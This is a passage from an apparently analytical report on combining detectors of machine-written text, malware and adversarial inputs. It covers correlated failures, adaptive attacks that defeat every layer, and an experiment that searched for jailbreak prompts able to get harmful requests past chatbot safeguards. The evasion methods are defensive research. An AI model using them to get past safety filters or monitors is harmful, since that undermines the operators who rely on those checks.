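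| Set-up | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1% | 30% |
| One layer, lower threshold | 2% | 21% |
| "Any" rule, thresholds unchanged | 2% | 9% |
| "Any" rule, each layer tightened to 0.5% | 1% | 15% |
| "All" rule, each layer loosened to 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Average of the two scores | 1% | 4% |

Tightening the thresholds removes part of the gain, since each layer now misses 39% and the pair 15%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 27%, barely better than one layer alone. Even with the thresholds unchanged, the correlated pair misses 19.5%, only slightly less than the 21% the operator could get by lowering a single layer's threshold. If the false flags also had a correlation of 0.5, more of them would overlap, so the operator could tighten less and the pair would miss 24%.

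Real detector scores can give much worse results than scores that follow bell curves. GPTZero missed every machine-written text when Jabarian and Imas capped its false positive rate at 0.5%, so it would have added nothing as one of two layers with that limit.

The "all" rule does surprisingly well in the table because each layer can flag texts very readily. But this depends on the layers' false flags being independent. If their false flags had a correlation of 0.5, two layers that each flag 10% of human texts would together flag 5.5%, instead of the 1% expected under independence. An attacker also has to fool only one layer to avoid being flagged.

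Averaging works best here because it uses borderline evidence. With scores measured in standard deviations above the human average, the tightened "any" rule flags a text that reaches 2.58 on either layer, while the average needs to reach only 1.64 because independent errors partly cancel. A text that scores 2.2 on both layers is therefore flagged by the average but not by the "any" rule. A text that scores 3 on one layer and 0 on the other is flagged only by the "any" rule. An attacker who can make one layer's score very low can therefore use it to offset a high score on the other when the scores are averaged.

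A trained final model can have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that the component that weights the layers may favour those that are easiest to fool.

### Why separately built systems fail together

It seems natural to expect systems built separately by different people to make independent errors. Software engineers relied on this idea in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea.

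Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. One of the Virginia versions failed on 323 inputs, and one California version also failed on all of them.

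The programmers had made similar mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

The experiment used students and short programs, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and suggested that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared failures.

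But the separate versions did help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single versions, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular group.

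### Hard cases and different methods

Littlewood and colleagues explain the shared failures with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Even if two programs fail independently on any given input, a failure by one suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely. The chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard.

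Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance:

joint misses = m1·m2 + covariance of the two layers' difficulties

A covariance can be negative, so two layers can in theory do better than two independent layers. In the invented example below, half the machine texts are plain and half have been translated into another language and back. Layers A and B do worse on the same texts, while C uses a different method.

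| | Plain texts | Translated texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Missed by B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Missed by C | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Missed by both A and B | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| Missed by both A and C | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three layers perform equally well when tested alone, but A and C together miss fewer than half as many texts as A and B. Real detectors can also fail on different texts. For example, translation defeated Binoculars but not RADAR. But some texts, such as those from generators that sample words at random, were hard for all of Shill and Nandi's detectors.

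Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the covariance formula to programs that detect intruders on a computer network. They point out that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, and recommend measuring each detector separately on every type of attack. These measurements also limit how many texts two layers can both miss, because that number can't exceed what the better layer for that type misses alone. A and C therefore both miss at most 10% of each type, however closely their errors are related.

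Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much safeguards fail together because some requests are easier to get through than others. They put seven safeguards around an older chatbot, including a filter for improbable text, a classifier for harmful content and two probes that read the chatbot's internal state. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. The classifier stopped almost everything. Among the other safeguards, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same search with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how easy it was to get each request through without a safeguard removed 71% of the association between the safeguards. These differences between requests seemed to be the main reason the safeguards failed together.

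### An attacker who looks for the overlap

The averages above apply to a fixed mix of documents, but an attacker can change the mix. If a school uses layers A and B, someone who translates every essay gets 25% of them past both, instead of 13%. The attacker can also keep making new versions of a document until one falls below every threshold. A low correlation on ordinary documents means that few of them fall below every threshold, but it doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to find a version that does.

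He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, demonstrated the problem using image classifiers. They combined three published detectors of tampered images under the "any" rule. Their attacker knew all three detectors and treated them as a single detector whose score was the highest of the three. An optimiser adjusted the pixels until the image fooled the classifier and this highest score fell below the threshold. The attack needed an average distortion of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, which is about 60% more but still too little for a person to see.

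Images built to evade one detector often got past another. Those built against either of the first two detectors got past the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little protection. Images built against the third got past the first two only about 20% of the time.

He and colleagues also tested layers designed to complement each other. One defence reduces the number of colours in an image and separately smooths it, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It had given the right verdict on 99.74% of a test set split equally between altered and unaltered images when attackers didn't know about it, but attackers who did know evaded it with every image. Evading the combination required 23% more distortion than evading colour reduction alone on handwritten digits, but less on colour photographs.

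These results show that an "any" rule still gives an attacker a single score to optimise against, and that layers which look complementary may not be. They don't carry over directly to documents, because a distortion that grows by 60% can remain invisible in a picture, but 60% more rewriting of an essay may produce clumsy sentences or wrong facts.

Later work found similar failures in newer defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. At least two of the defences combined several models. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, cites an experiment by Rigaki and Garcia in which models that voted together were not necessarily more robust to attacks than single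 models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions from tests of individual safeguards with the results of attacks on the assembled system. Without the strong classifier, the best single safeguard let through 65% of the attacks. The expected figure for all six together was 47%, the share of requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. The actual figure was 57%, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

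The assembled system also blocked more harmless requests. It blocked 83% of a test set, compared with the 60% that at least one of its seven safeguards blocked when each was tested separately. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the reply, which affects what the others receive. Detectors that only read a finished document don't interfere with each other in this way, but cleaning the text first can cause extra false flags, as Unicode's full list of look-alike characters did.

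### Layers that demand different changes

An extra layer makes evasion harder when the edits needed to evade it differ from those that evade the existing layers. For two detectors with linear scores, geometry gives the size of the effect. The smallest edit that lowers one score moves the document's features in the direction opposite to that detector's weights. If the second detector's weights point the same way as the first's, the same edit lowers both scores. The table compares the size of the edit needed to lower both scores by a fixed amount with the size needed to lower only one, assuming the two sets of weights have the same length.

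| Angle between the weights | Size of the edit |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 |
| 90° | 1.4 |
| 120° | 2.0 |
| 150° | 3.9 |
| 180° | impossible |

A second layer that measures an unrelated feature makes the edit needed to evade detection only 41% larger. Layers have to conflict to do much better, so that lowering one score tends to raise the other. For example, one layer could flag text that is too predictable and another could flag text that is too improbable, as some of AuthorMist's rewrites were. But the operator has to leave room for human writing between the two thresholds, and a careful attacker can aim for that range. Cheng and colleagues' guided paraphrases had about the same average perplexity as human texts.

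Several layers help most when evading one means failing another that checks for something the attacker can't give up, such as factual accuracy. For example, a student can make an essay less predictable by changing names and dates, but a fact-checking layer would then flag the errors.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) proposes a similar approach for detecting malicious programs. It found no single defence that withstood both attacks that alter the numbers a detector extracts from a file and attacks that rewrite the file itself. It suggests training one detector against each type of attack and applying the "any" rule, so an attacker would have to evade both detectors at once. The proposal is untested, and its effect on false positives is unknown.

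Using detectors that rely on different evidence also seems to help when a final model combines their scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for harmful chatbot conversations, tested weighted averages of two scores. Pairing a classifier with a probe of the chatbot's internal state brought a larger gain than pairing two similar classifiers of different sizes, which helped modestly. The researchers chose the weights on the same test set they used to measure the gains, so all the gains may be somewhat exaggerated.

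Adding a layer that uses a different method helps little against an attack that the layer never catches. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a string of optimised gibberish, but none of 100 fluent attack prompts.

### What the attacker learns from a failed attempt

An attacker makes faster progress after learning which layer caught a document. Suppose that each new version has probability p of getting past any one of n layers, independently of the others. An attacker who hears only "rejected" has to wait for a version that passes all the layers at once. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, also considers an attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt and, after beating a layer once, can always beat it again. This attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average.

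| Layers | Average failures, hearing only "rejected" | Average failures, beating one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 411 | 12 |
| 10 | 169,350 | 23 |

An attacker's failed attempts grow exponentially with the number of layers if the attacker gets no feedback, but with feedback each layer adds only about two. A document attacker would usually fall between these cases, because an edit that gets past the second layer may trigger the first again, especially if the layers conflict.

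Failed attempts also give the operator a chance to notice the attack. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the operator, Lohn's formula gives the learning attacker a 55% chance of beating five layers unnoticed and a 30% chance of beating ten. A website operator who logs rejected submissions could check them for many slightly different versions of one document.

Limiting feedback doesn't help if the attacker can run copies of every layer in private, which is easy for detectors with public code. Hiding which layer flagged an essay gives attackers less to work with, but it also makes it harder for a student who wrote the essay honestly to answer the accusation.

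## What do experiments with several detectors show?

A second layer helps against an attack only if the attack doesn't transfer to it. Ranganath and Ramesh measured transfer directly with StealthRL, their rewriting model. They trained it to lower a weighted average of two detector scores, 60% from OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text and 40% from Fast-DetectGPT. They then ran the rewrites through both detectors and through two others not used in training: Binoculars and the MAGE detector, a classifier released with the collection that supplied their texts.

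### A rewriter trained against two detectors

StealthRL rewrote each text once and made no further queries to any detector. The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector caught at two false positive rates (FPRs).

| Detector | Used in training | Untouched, 1% FPR | Rewritten, 1% FPR | Untouched, 5% FPR | Rewritten, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | yes | 20.3% | 0.2% | 39.7% | 2.2% |
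| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 38.8% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | no | 36.7% | 0.2% | 48.1% | 0.5% |
| MAGE | no | 84.3% | 8.9% | 93.4% | 27.2% |

StealthRL's attack transferred almost completely to Binoculars and largely to MAGE. At the stricter threshold, three of the four detectors flagged 0.2% of the rewrites and 1% of human texts, so they were five times as likely to flag a human text as to flag a rewrite. Two repeat runs with different random choices gave nearly the same rates.

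These figures also put bounds on the four detectors' combined detection rate. Under the "any" rule, the operator would have caught at least 8.9%, the rate for MAGE alone, and at most 9.5%, the sum of the four rates. Adding the other three detectors to MAGE would therefore have raised the detection rate by no more than 0.6 percentage points, while the combined FPR could have risen from 1% to as much as 4%.

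However, these detectors were weak to begin with, missing an average of 55% of the untouched texts at a 1% FPR. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars on two versions of GPT-2, which are much smaller and older than the Falcon models its developers used, so the result may not show much about how Binoculars performs at full strength. MAGE, by contrast, had an advantage because its developers trained it on the same collection. StealthRL's rewrites also often failed the entailment test, so some of the evasion came from changing the texts' meaning.

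Gentler attacks transferred less well to MAGE. Ranganath and Ramesh ran versions of AuthorMist and of detector-guided paraphrasing that used only RoBERTa's scores. Both cut Binoculars' detection rate to about 4% or 5%, but MAGE still detected about two thirds of the rewrites. Adding MAGE to the other three detectors would have helped a great deal against these attacks, but no more than using MAGE alone.

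### Would flagging both extremes help?

Binoculars usually scored StealthRL's rewrites as more human-like than human-written text (AUROC 0.055), so an operator could flag unusually human-like scores as well as machine-like ones.

An AUROC far below 0.5 can also result from reading a score backwards, which is easy to do with Binoculars because its low scores indicate machine writing. That may explain the 0.217 that Creanga and Dinu report for Binoculars on unaltered text. Ranganath and Ramesh read the scores in the right direction, since their AUROC for unaltered text was 0.705. Their rewrites did overshoot, with an average perplexity under GPT-2 of 149, compared with 27 for the machine originals.

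The operator could keep the FPR at 1% by setting two thresholds, one that flags the 0.5% of human texts with the most machine-like scores and a new one that flags the 0.5% with the most human-like scores. If human and rewritten texts had bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.055 would mean that the new threshold caught about 38% of the rewrites, up from 0.2%. This estimate is rough, because under the same assumption Binoculars would catch 6% of the untouched texts at a 1% FPR, but it caught 37%.

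This would require a stricter threshold for ordinary machine text and would lead the operator to wrongly accuse a new group of writers. People with an odd vocabulary or many spelling mistakes presumably write some of the most improbable human texts. Flagging them would reverse one of the few advantages that likelihood-based detectors give unusual writers.

A two-sided threshold would also catch few of the guided paraphrases in the same experiment. Their AUROC on Binoculars was 0.511, which means their scores were almost exactly in the middle of the human range. The threshold would mainly catch text from attackers who had pushed the score further than they needed to.

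### Three kinds of evidence in one ensemble

Unlike Ranganath and Ramesh, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) combined their detectors' verdicts in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*. They used three components: a RoBERTa classifier, Binoculars and a set of five simple text measurements (average word length, variety of vocabulary, frequency of punctuation, variation in sentence length and the share of very common words). A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turned these into a verdict. They built a separate forest for each of the seven ways to choose one or more of the three components.

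They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the attack, they put 201 machine texts through GPTinf, a commercial humanizer, and mixed the results with 201 human texts.

| Components | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Text measurements | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
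| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| Measurements and RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 |
| Measurements and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa and Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Before the attack, every combination did better than any component alone. Afterwards, the full ensemble still did best, but each of the other three combinations did worse than its better member. Adding Binoculars to RoBERTa, for example, lowered the score from 0.659 to 0.577. Training on ordinary text had led the forest to rely on Binoculars, and it still did so after the humanizer had made the Binoculars scores misleading. The "any" rule would have avoided this.

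The full ensemble's lead of 0.003 over the five text measurements amounts to one or two texts in a test of this size. Both also score barely higher than a program that flagged every text would. Half of the 402 texts were machine-written, so such a program would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. A detector with an F1 of 0.672 may therefore have almost stopped distinguishing the two groups.

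The size of the fall is also uncertain because the "before" scores come from a test set of about 73,000 texts and the "after" scores from the sample of 402. F1 depends on the proportion of machine texts, and a small sample may contain texts that are harder to classify. To isolate the humanizer's effect, the researchers would have needed scores for the same 201 machine texts before rewriting. Shportko and Verbitsky write that RoBERTa showed almost no degradation, but their table gives a loss of 0.099.

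A layer that uses a different kind of evidence isn't necessarily useful. Creanga and Dinu tested a detector that follows the sequence of events in a text, using verbs to represent events. They expected it to withstand look-alike letters, but those letters changed 70% of the verbs it extracted, and paraphrasing changed 87%. Even on unaltered text, its AUROC ranged from 0.385 to 0.577 across five kinds of writing, and a layer near chance would mostly add noise to an average. Creanga and Dinu describe an ensemble that gives this detector half of the total weight, but they don't report how the ensemble performed.

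### Detectors with different training

Transfer can also fail completely. Galat and Rizoiu compared their detector, retrained on the 2025 attacks and old prose, with three classifiers trained only on PAN contest data. Styles that evaded the retrained detector tended to fail against the three classifiers, and vice versa. The next table pairs the retrained detector with one of the three, a large RoBERTa model whose training included look-alike letters. Under the "any" rule, the pair's miss rate for a style can't exceed the lower of the two detectors' miss rates.

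| Claude's style | Missed by retrained detector | Missed by PAN-trained RoBERTa | Missed by both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped-down "caveman" prose | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Stream of consciousness | 9% | 65% | 9% |
| Imitation of Jorge Luis Borges | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| Old style, modelled on Claude's own paragraph | 85% | 11% | 11% |
| Imitation of W. G. Sebald | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Old style, from instructions alone | 66% | 4% | 4% |

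Each detector missed more than four in five texts in at least one style, but together they would have missed no more than about one in nine in any of these styles. This is the best evidence for layering in the experiments on machine-written text. It is also close to the theoretical ideal, where different texts are hard for each of the two layers.

The effect on false positives is less clear. Galat and Rizoiu flagged a text when its score reached 0.5, without first fixing a false positive rate (FPR). The highest FPR reported for another version of the retrained detector was 4%. If both detectors in the pair had that rate, the "any" rule would flag between 4% and 8% of human texts. With stricter thresholds, the limits in the table would no longer hold.

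The researchers also generated new texts to test the PAN-trained classifiers, so the limits assume that the two batches were alike. The choice of second layer matters even among models trained on the same PAN data. A smaller RoBERTa model missed 57% of the old-style texts modelled on Claude's own paragraph, compared with 18% for a large one. With the smaller model as the second layer, the limit for that style would rise from 11% to 57%.

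An attacker can respond to such differences by combining methods, as the winning attack of 2025 did with deliberate imperfections and translation. A detector based on word frequencies was vulnerable mainly to the imperfections, while four detectors that judge words in context were vulnerable mainly to translation. The combined attack still hardly affected Binoculars, whose miss rate rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, compared with 54 to 91 for the smaller RoBERTa model. An operator with Binoculars as a second layer would have kept most of whatever protection it gave on text without the attack.

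### An attacker who tests every layer

The styles in the table weren't chosen to defeat the pair, but Galat and Rizoiu then looked for texts that would pass eight detectors: the three PAN-trained classifiers, the retrained detector, two likelihood-based detectors and two language models acting as judges. Nearly all of their choices came from the 300 narrated stream-of-consciousness texts, about 15 for each of 20 topics. Six of the eight detectors accepted at least 97% of these texts as human. The retrained detector accepted 65%, and GPT-5.4, the stricter of the two language models, accepted 51%.

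If the eight verdicts were independent, a text's chance of passing all of them would be the product of the pass rates, about 31%, and flagging every text that fails any of the eight would still catch more than two in three. Whatever the dependence between the verdicts, the chance of passing all eight must be between 8% and 51%.

But an attacker needs only one good text per topic. If each text has a 31% chance of passing every detector, the chance that at least one of 15 independent tries passes them all is over 99%. If each has an 8% chance, it is about 71%. For each topic, the researchers chose the text whose worst detector score was best, and that text passed all eight detectors in 17 of 20 topics (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%). More tries don't help much when the topic itself is difficult, as with the music-criticism essay.

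This attacker had copies of all the detectors and could discard failed attempts in private, unlike a student who has to submit each version to a teacher.

### Three measurements from one detector

An operator can also add layers by running one detector on altered versions of the text. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) base *Triospect* on the observation that humanizers change a text's wording much more than its content. Their program works in three steps.

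1. A small language model simplifies the text, keeping its content but replacing most of its wording. It also writes a version that keeps the wording's style but substitutes a generic topic, so that a story about a lost puppy becomes one about a lost kitten.
2. A likelihood-based detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, scores the original and both versions.
3. The program compares the three scores with those of known human and machine texts. It fits a three-dimensional bell curve to each group and calculates which group the new text is more likely to belong to.

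Human text can still look human after a language model has simplified it. The researchers suggest that this is because the content of human writing includes more specific and unexpected details, which survive the simplification.

They tested the method on texts altered by human editors, three commercial humanizers and two rewriting prompts, and on the attacks in RAID. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate with Fast-DetectGPT as the underlying detector.

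| Texts | Original score only | All three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before humanizing | 81% | 84% |
| After humanizing | 31% | 44% |
| RAID, with attacks | 39% | 61% |

The gain is substantial, though more than half of the humanized texts still escaped detection. With Binoculars as the underlying detector, the detection rate on humanized texts rose only from 30% to 35%. The simplified version accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the mixed humanized collection. The human texts in the humanizing test were unaltered, so these rates don't measure how often the program would flag a person's own essay after they ran it through a humanizer.

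The synonym attack showed the weakness of taking several scores from the same detector. Under this attack, the original score had a correlation of about 0.8 with each of the other two, compared with 0.69 and 0.75 under other attacks. Binoculars alone made 108 errors, all of them missed machine texts. With all three scores, it missed 99 machine texts but also wrongly flagged 19 human texts, for a total of 118 errors.

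None of these attacks targeted Triospect. An attacker could train a rewriter on its final score, as Ranganath and Ramesh did with a weighted average, but each score would take 2.1 seconds to compute, about ten times as long as Fast-DetectGPT's 0.2 seconds. The rewriter might have to add or change details so that even the simplified version looked human. A reader who knows the facts could notice these changes, which a likelihood-based detector would miss.

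### When two academic detectors agree

Schools are more likely to buy a second commercial detector than to build an ensemble. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* provides data for calculating how much a second detector would add. Its researchers tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI writing tools like Gemini existed. They also tested three versions of each abstract that Gemini 3 Flash had revised or written from scratch. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts. Pangram caught 80.6% of the Gemini versions, and GPTZero caught 55.8%.

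The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two detectors give the same verdict with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.50 across all the originals and machine versions. Given the two detection rates, chance agreement is about 48%, so the detectors must have agreed on about 74% of the texts. This implies that only about 5% of all machine versions were caught by GPTZero but missed by Pangram. The "any" rule would therefore have raised detection from Pangram's 80.6% to about 85%, compared with 91% if the detectors' misses had been independent. It would have produced no false accusations in this sample, but with only 306 abstracts, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

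The researchers then ran all the texts through a humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram now caught 1.5% of the machine versions and GPTZero 4.0%, so the "any" rule could catch at most 5.5%. Kappa fell to 0.20 even though the detectors still agreed on roughly 95% of texts, because two detectors that pass almost everything would agree nearly that often by chance. Low kappa is therefore a poor guide to the value of a second layer when both layers rarely flag anything.

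Two detectors can have similar detection rates on one kind of text and very different rates on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a version of Pangram with public code and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the machine texts in RAID. On texts that people had written together with a language model, Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. Pangram also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which less than a quarter of the text was machine-generated. Whether Pangram is a better layer than Binoculars depends on whether the operator wants to flag documents with so little machine-generated text.

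Detectors can share false positives as well as misses. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 essays by non-native speakers. Schnell notes that 89 of the essays received at least one flag and 18 received all seven. The "any" rule would therefore have flagged 98% of the essays, and the "all" rule 20%. Requiring unanimity would have protected these students much more if the detectors' errors had been independent. With an average FPR of 61.3%, we would then expect all seven to flag no more than about three essays.

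Innocent editing can also shift detectors' scores in opposite directions. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional language editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower machine scores and others gave them higher ones, but the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. Under the "any" rule, an edit that clears a writer with one detector may cause another to flag them.

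### Antivirus programs as layers

Layers are standard for detecting malicious files, and services such as VirusTotal run dozens of scanners on each upload. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) used VirusTotal to test 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malicious programs that had attacked decoy computers in 2008. They resubmitted each program daily for up to 30 days. After removing the six worst products, they calculated how every possible group of the other 26 would have done under the "any" rule.

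| Products in the group | Groups that missed nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 100% |

Even the worst pair of the 26 products missed less than 1% of submissions. But the products' failures were far from independent. At least one program got past 14 products on the same day. Since each product missed less than 10% of submissions overall, this would have been extremely unlikely if they had failed independently.

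Bishop and colleagues tested no innocent files, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They also tested only the part of each product that looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malicious files. Vendors eventually write a signature for almost every file they hear about, and VirusTotal shares its uploads with them. An "any" rule therefore catches a file as soon as the fastest vendor has a signature for it. Detectors of machine-written text have no comparable way to learn that a particular essay was generated. The malware's writers may have tried to avoid antivirus programs in general, but nothing suggests that they optimised against these particular groups of products.

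### Malicious files aimed at one layer

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested attacks aimed at particular layers. Their three detectors were MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes; EMBER-RF, a random forest that uses statistics about the bytes and text in a file; and ssdeep, a fuzzy hash. The attacking program kept the file working while it replaced instructions with equivalent ones or moved code around. It continued until the targeted detector gave the wrong verdict or it ran out of time or options.

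The table shows the share of 606 malicious programs that each rule caught. The second column gives the share of 101 unaltered benign programs that each rule flagged.

| Rule | Innocent programs flagged | No attack | Attack on MalConv | Attack on EMBER-RF | Attack on ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 39.6% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| At least two | 1.0% | 94.4% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 54.3% |
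| All | 0% | 54.1% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |

The attacks mostly failed to transfer to other detectors. The attack on MalConv cut its detection rate from 76% to 40%, but lowered ssdeep's only from 100% to 97%. The "any" rule therefore caught nearly all the malware, but it also flagged two in five innocent programs. Salman and colleagues favour a majority vote, which wrongly flagged only one of the 101 innocent programs. The majority vote withstood the attack on EMBER-RF, but its detection rate fell by 40 percentage points under the attack on ssdeep.

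The results overstate the performance of ssdeep and of every rule that relies on its vote. The researchers had put the test files' fingerprints in its database, so it recognised every unaltered file. The database wouldn't contain the fingerprint of a new malicious program. A majority vote would then require both MalConv and EMBER-RF to flag the program, which would make it much closer to the "all" rule.

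The researchers also altered innocent programs to look malicious, and the "any" rule then flagged up to 96% of them. The table omits these rates because altering innocent programs doesn't help an attacker hide malware. The rates would matter if an attacker wanted to flood the operator with false alarms.

No attack in this experiment targeted all three detectors at once. Salman and colleagues expect that evading a majority would take more changes and that these would expose the file as altered. They trained a classifier to recognise altered files, and it caught all 20 of the most heavily altered files while wrongly flagging one of 20 originals. On the 20 least altered files, it did no better than guessing. The test was small. The researchers also trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of alteration, so an attacker using a different method might make large changes without being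 detected.

### Disagreement as a warning

A combination of detectors can return a third verdict, "uncertain", when its members disagree. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, apply this idea inside a single detector, a random forest. Such a forest normally outputs only the class that most of its trees vote for. Smutz and Stavrou also use the margin of the vote, and show that the verdict is unreliable when enough trees disagree.

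Suppose that 96 of 100 trees vote "malicious" on an ordinary malicious file, and an attacker alters the file until only 45 do. The majority vote now classifies it as harmless, but a split of 45 to 55 is unusual for a harmless file, so the operator can send it to a person or a slower test. Smutz and Stavrou explain that a classifier has to extrapolate when a file differs greatly from the training examples. Trees that gave the same result on familiar files may then give different results.

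Treating a split vote among an ensemble's trees as suspicious makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to win by a wide margin. It also makes more work for the operator, because unusual innocent files can split the vote too. And the trees all use evidence from the same file, so an attacker may be able to change enough of it to change nearly all of their votes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote programs that search for the smallest change that reverses an ensemble's verdict. On images of handwritten digits, the ensembles were very easy to evade.

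Automated searches work on real files as well. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) made random changes to 500 malicious PDF files and kept the variants that still did harm. They found variants of all 500 that evaded the detectors they tested, PDFrate and Hidost. Attackers can also combine several methods, as Li and Li (2020) do in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* with a "mixture of attacks" on malware detectors.

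Disagreement between detectors would have been a useful warning that the Sebald imitations were machine-written, because one of Galat and Rizoiu's detectors usually missed them and another usually caught them. It would have flagged almost none of the humanized abstracts, because Pangram and GPTZero both misclassified nearly all of them.

### Did the attacker adapt to the whole combination?

The next table groups the experiments by what the attacker had optimised against. Commercial humanizers are in a separate group because it is unclear whether their makers tested them on these detectors.

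| Attacker had adapted to | Experiment | Result for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| No particular layer | Antivirus products, 2008 | 25% of pairs and 87% of groups of five missed nothing |
| No particular layer | Claude's styles, two detectors | Missed at most 11% of any style |
| Unknown | Abstracts after Undetectable AI | Caught at most 5.5% |
| Unknown | Three-part ensemble after GPTinf | F1 of 0.672, against 0.668 for its best member |
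| One layer | Altered malicious programs, majority vote | Caught 54% to 95% |
| Two of four layers | StealthRL, all four detectors | Caught at most 9.5% |
| Every layer | StealthRL, the two detectors used in training | Caught at most 0.4% |
| Every layer | Claude's texts selected against eight detectors and judges | All eight passed a text for 17 of 20 topics |

Triospect falls between the first two groups, because its tests mixed commercial humanizers with simpler attacks.

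Both attackers who adapted to every layer succeeded almost completely, but weak layers and free choice of style helped them. The two detectors used to train StealthRL could have caught at most 59% of the texts before any attack, and the narrated texts would be unsuitable for most school assignments. The results for humanized abstracts and for StealthRL on all four detectors show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the whole combination. The combinations that held up best faced attacks that one of their detectors already handled well. None of these experiments on documents tested the same attack on the same layers both when the attacker knew one layer and when the attacker knew all of them, as He and colleagues did for images, so they don't measure the separate effect of adaptation.

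## What evidence from outside the document can serve as a separate layer?

Nearly all the layers in those experiments analyzed the same finished text, so one rewrite could evade several of them at once. An operator can also look for evidence beyond the words themselves. The company that runs the generator may have used a secret key to watermark the text, or may have kept a copy of the output. The supposed author may have other writing to compare, earlier drafts, or time to answer questions. Such evidence is a useful layer if an attacker who has beaten a wording-based detector must do more work to get past it.

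### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and a few of the preceding words determine it, so a key holder can later check whether a text's word choices agree with the key.

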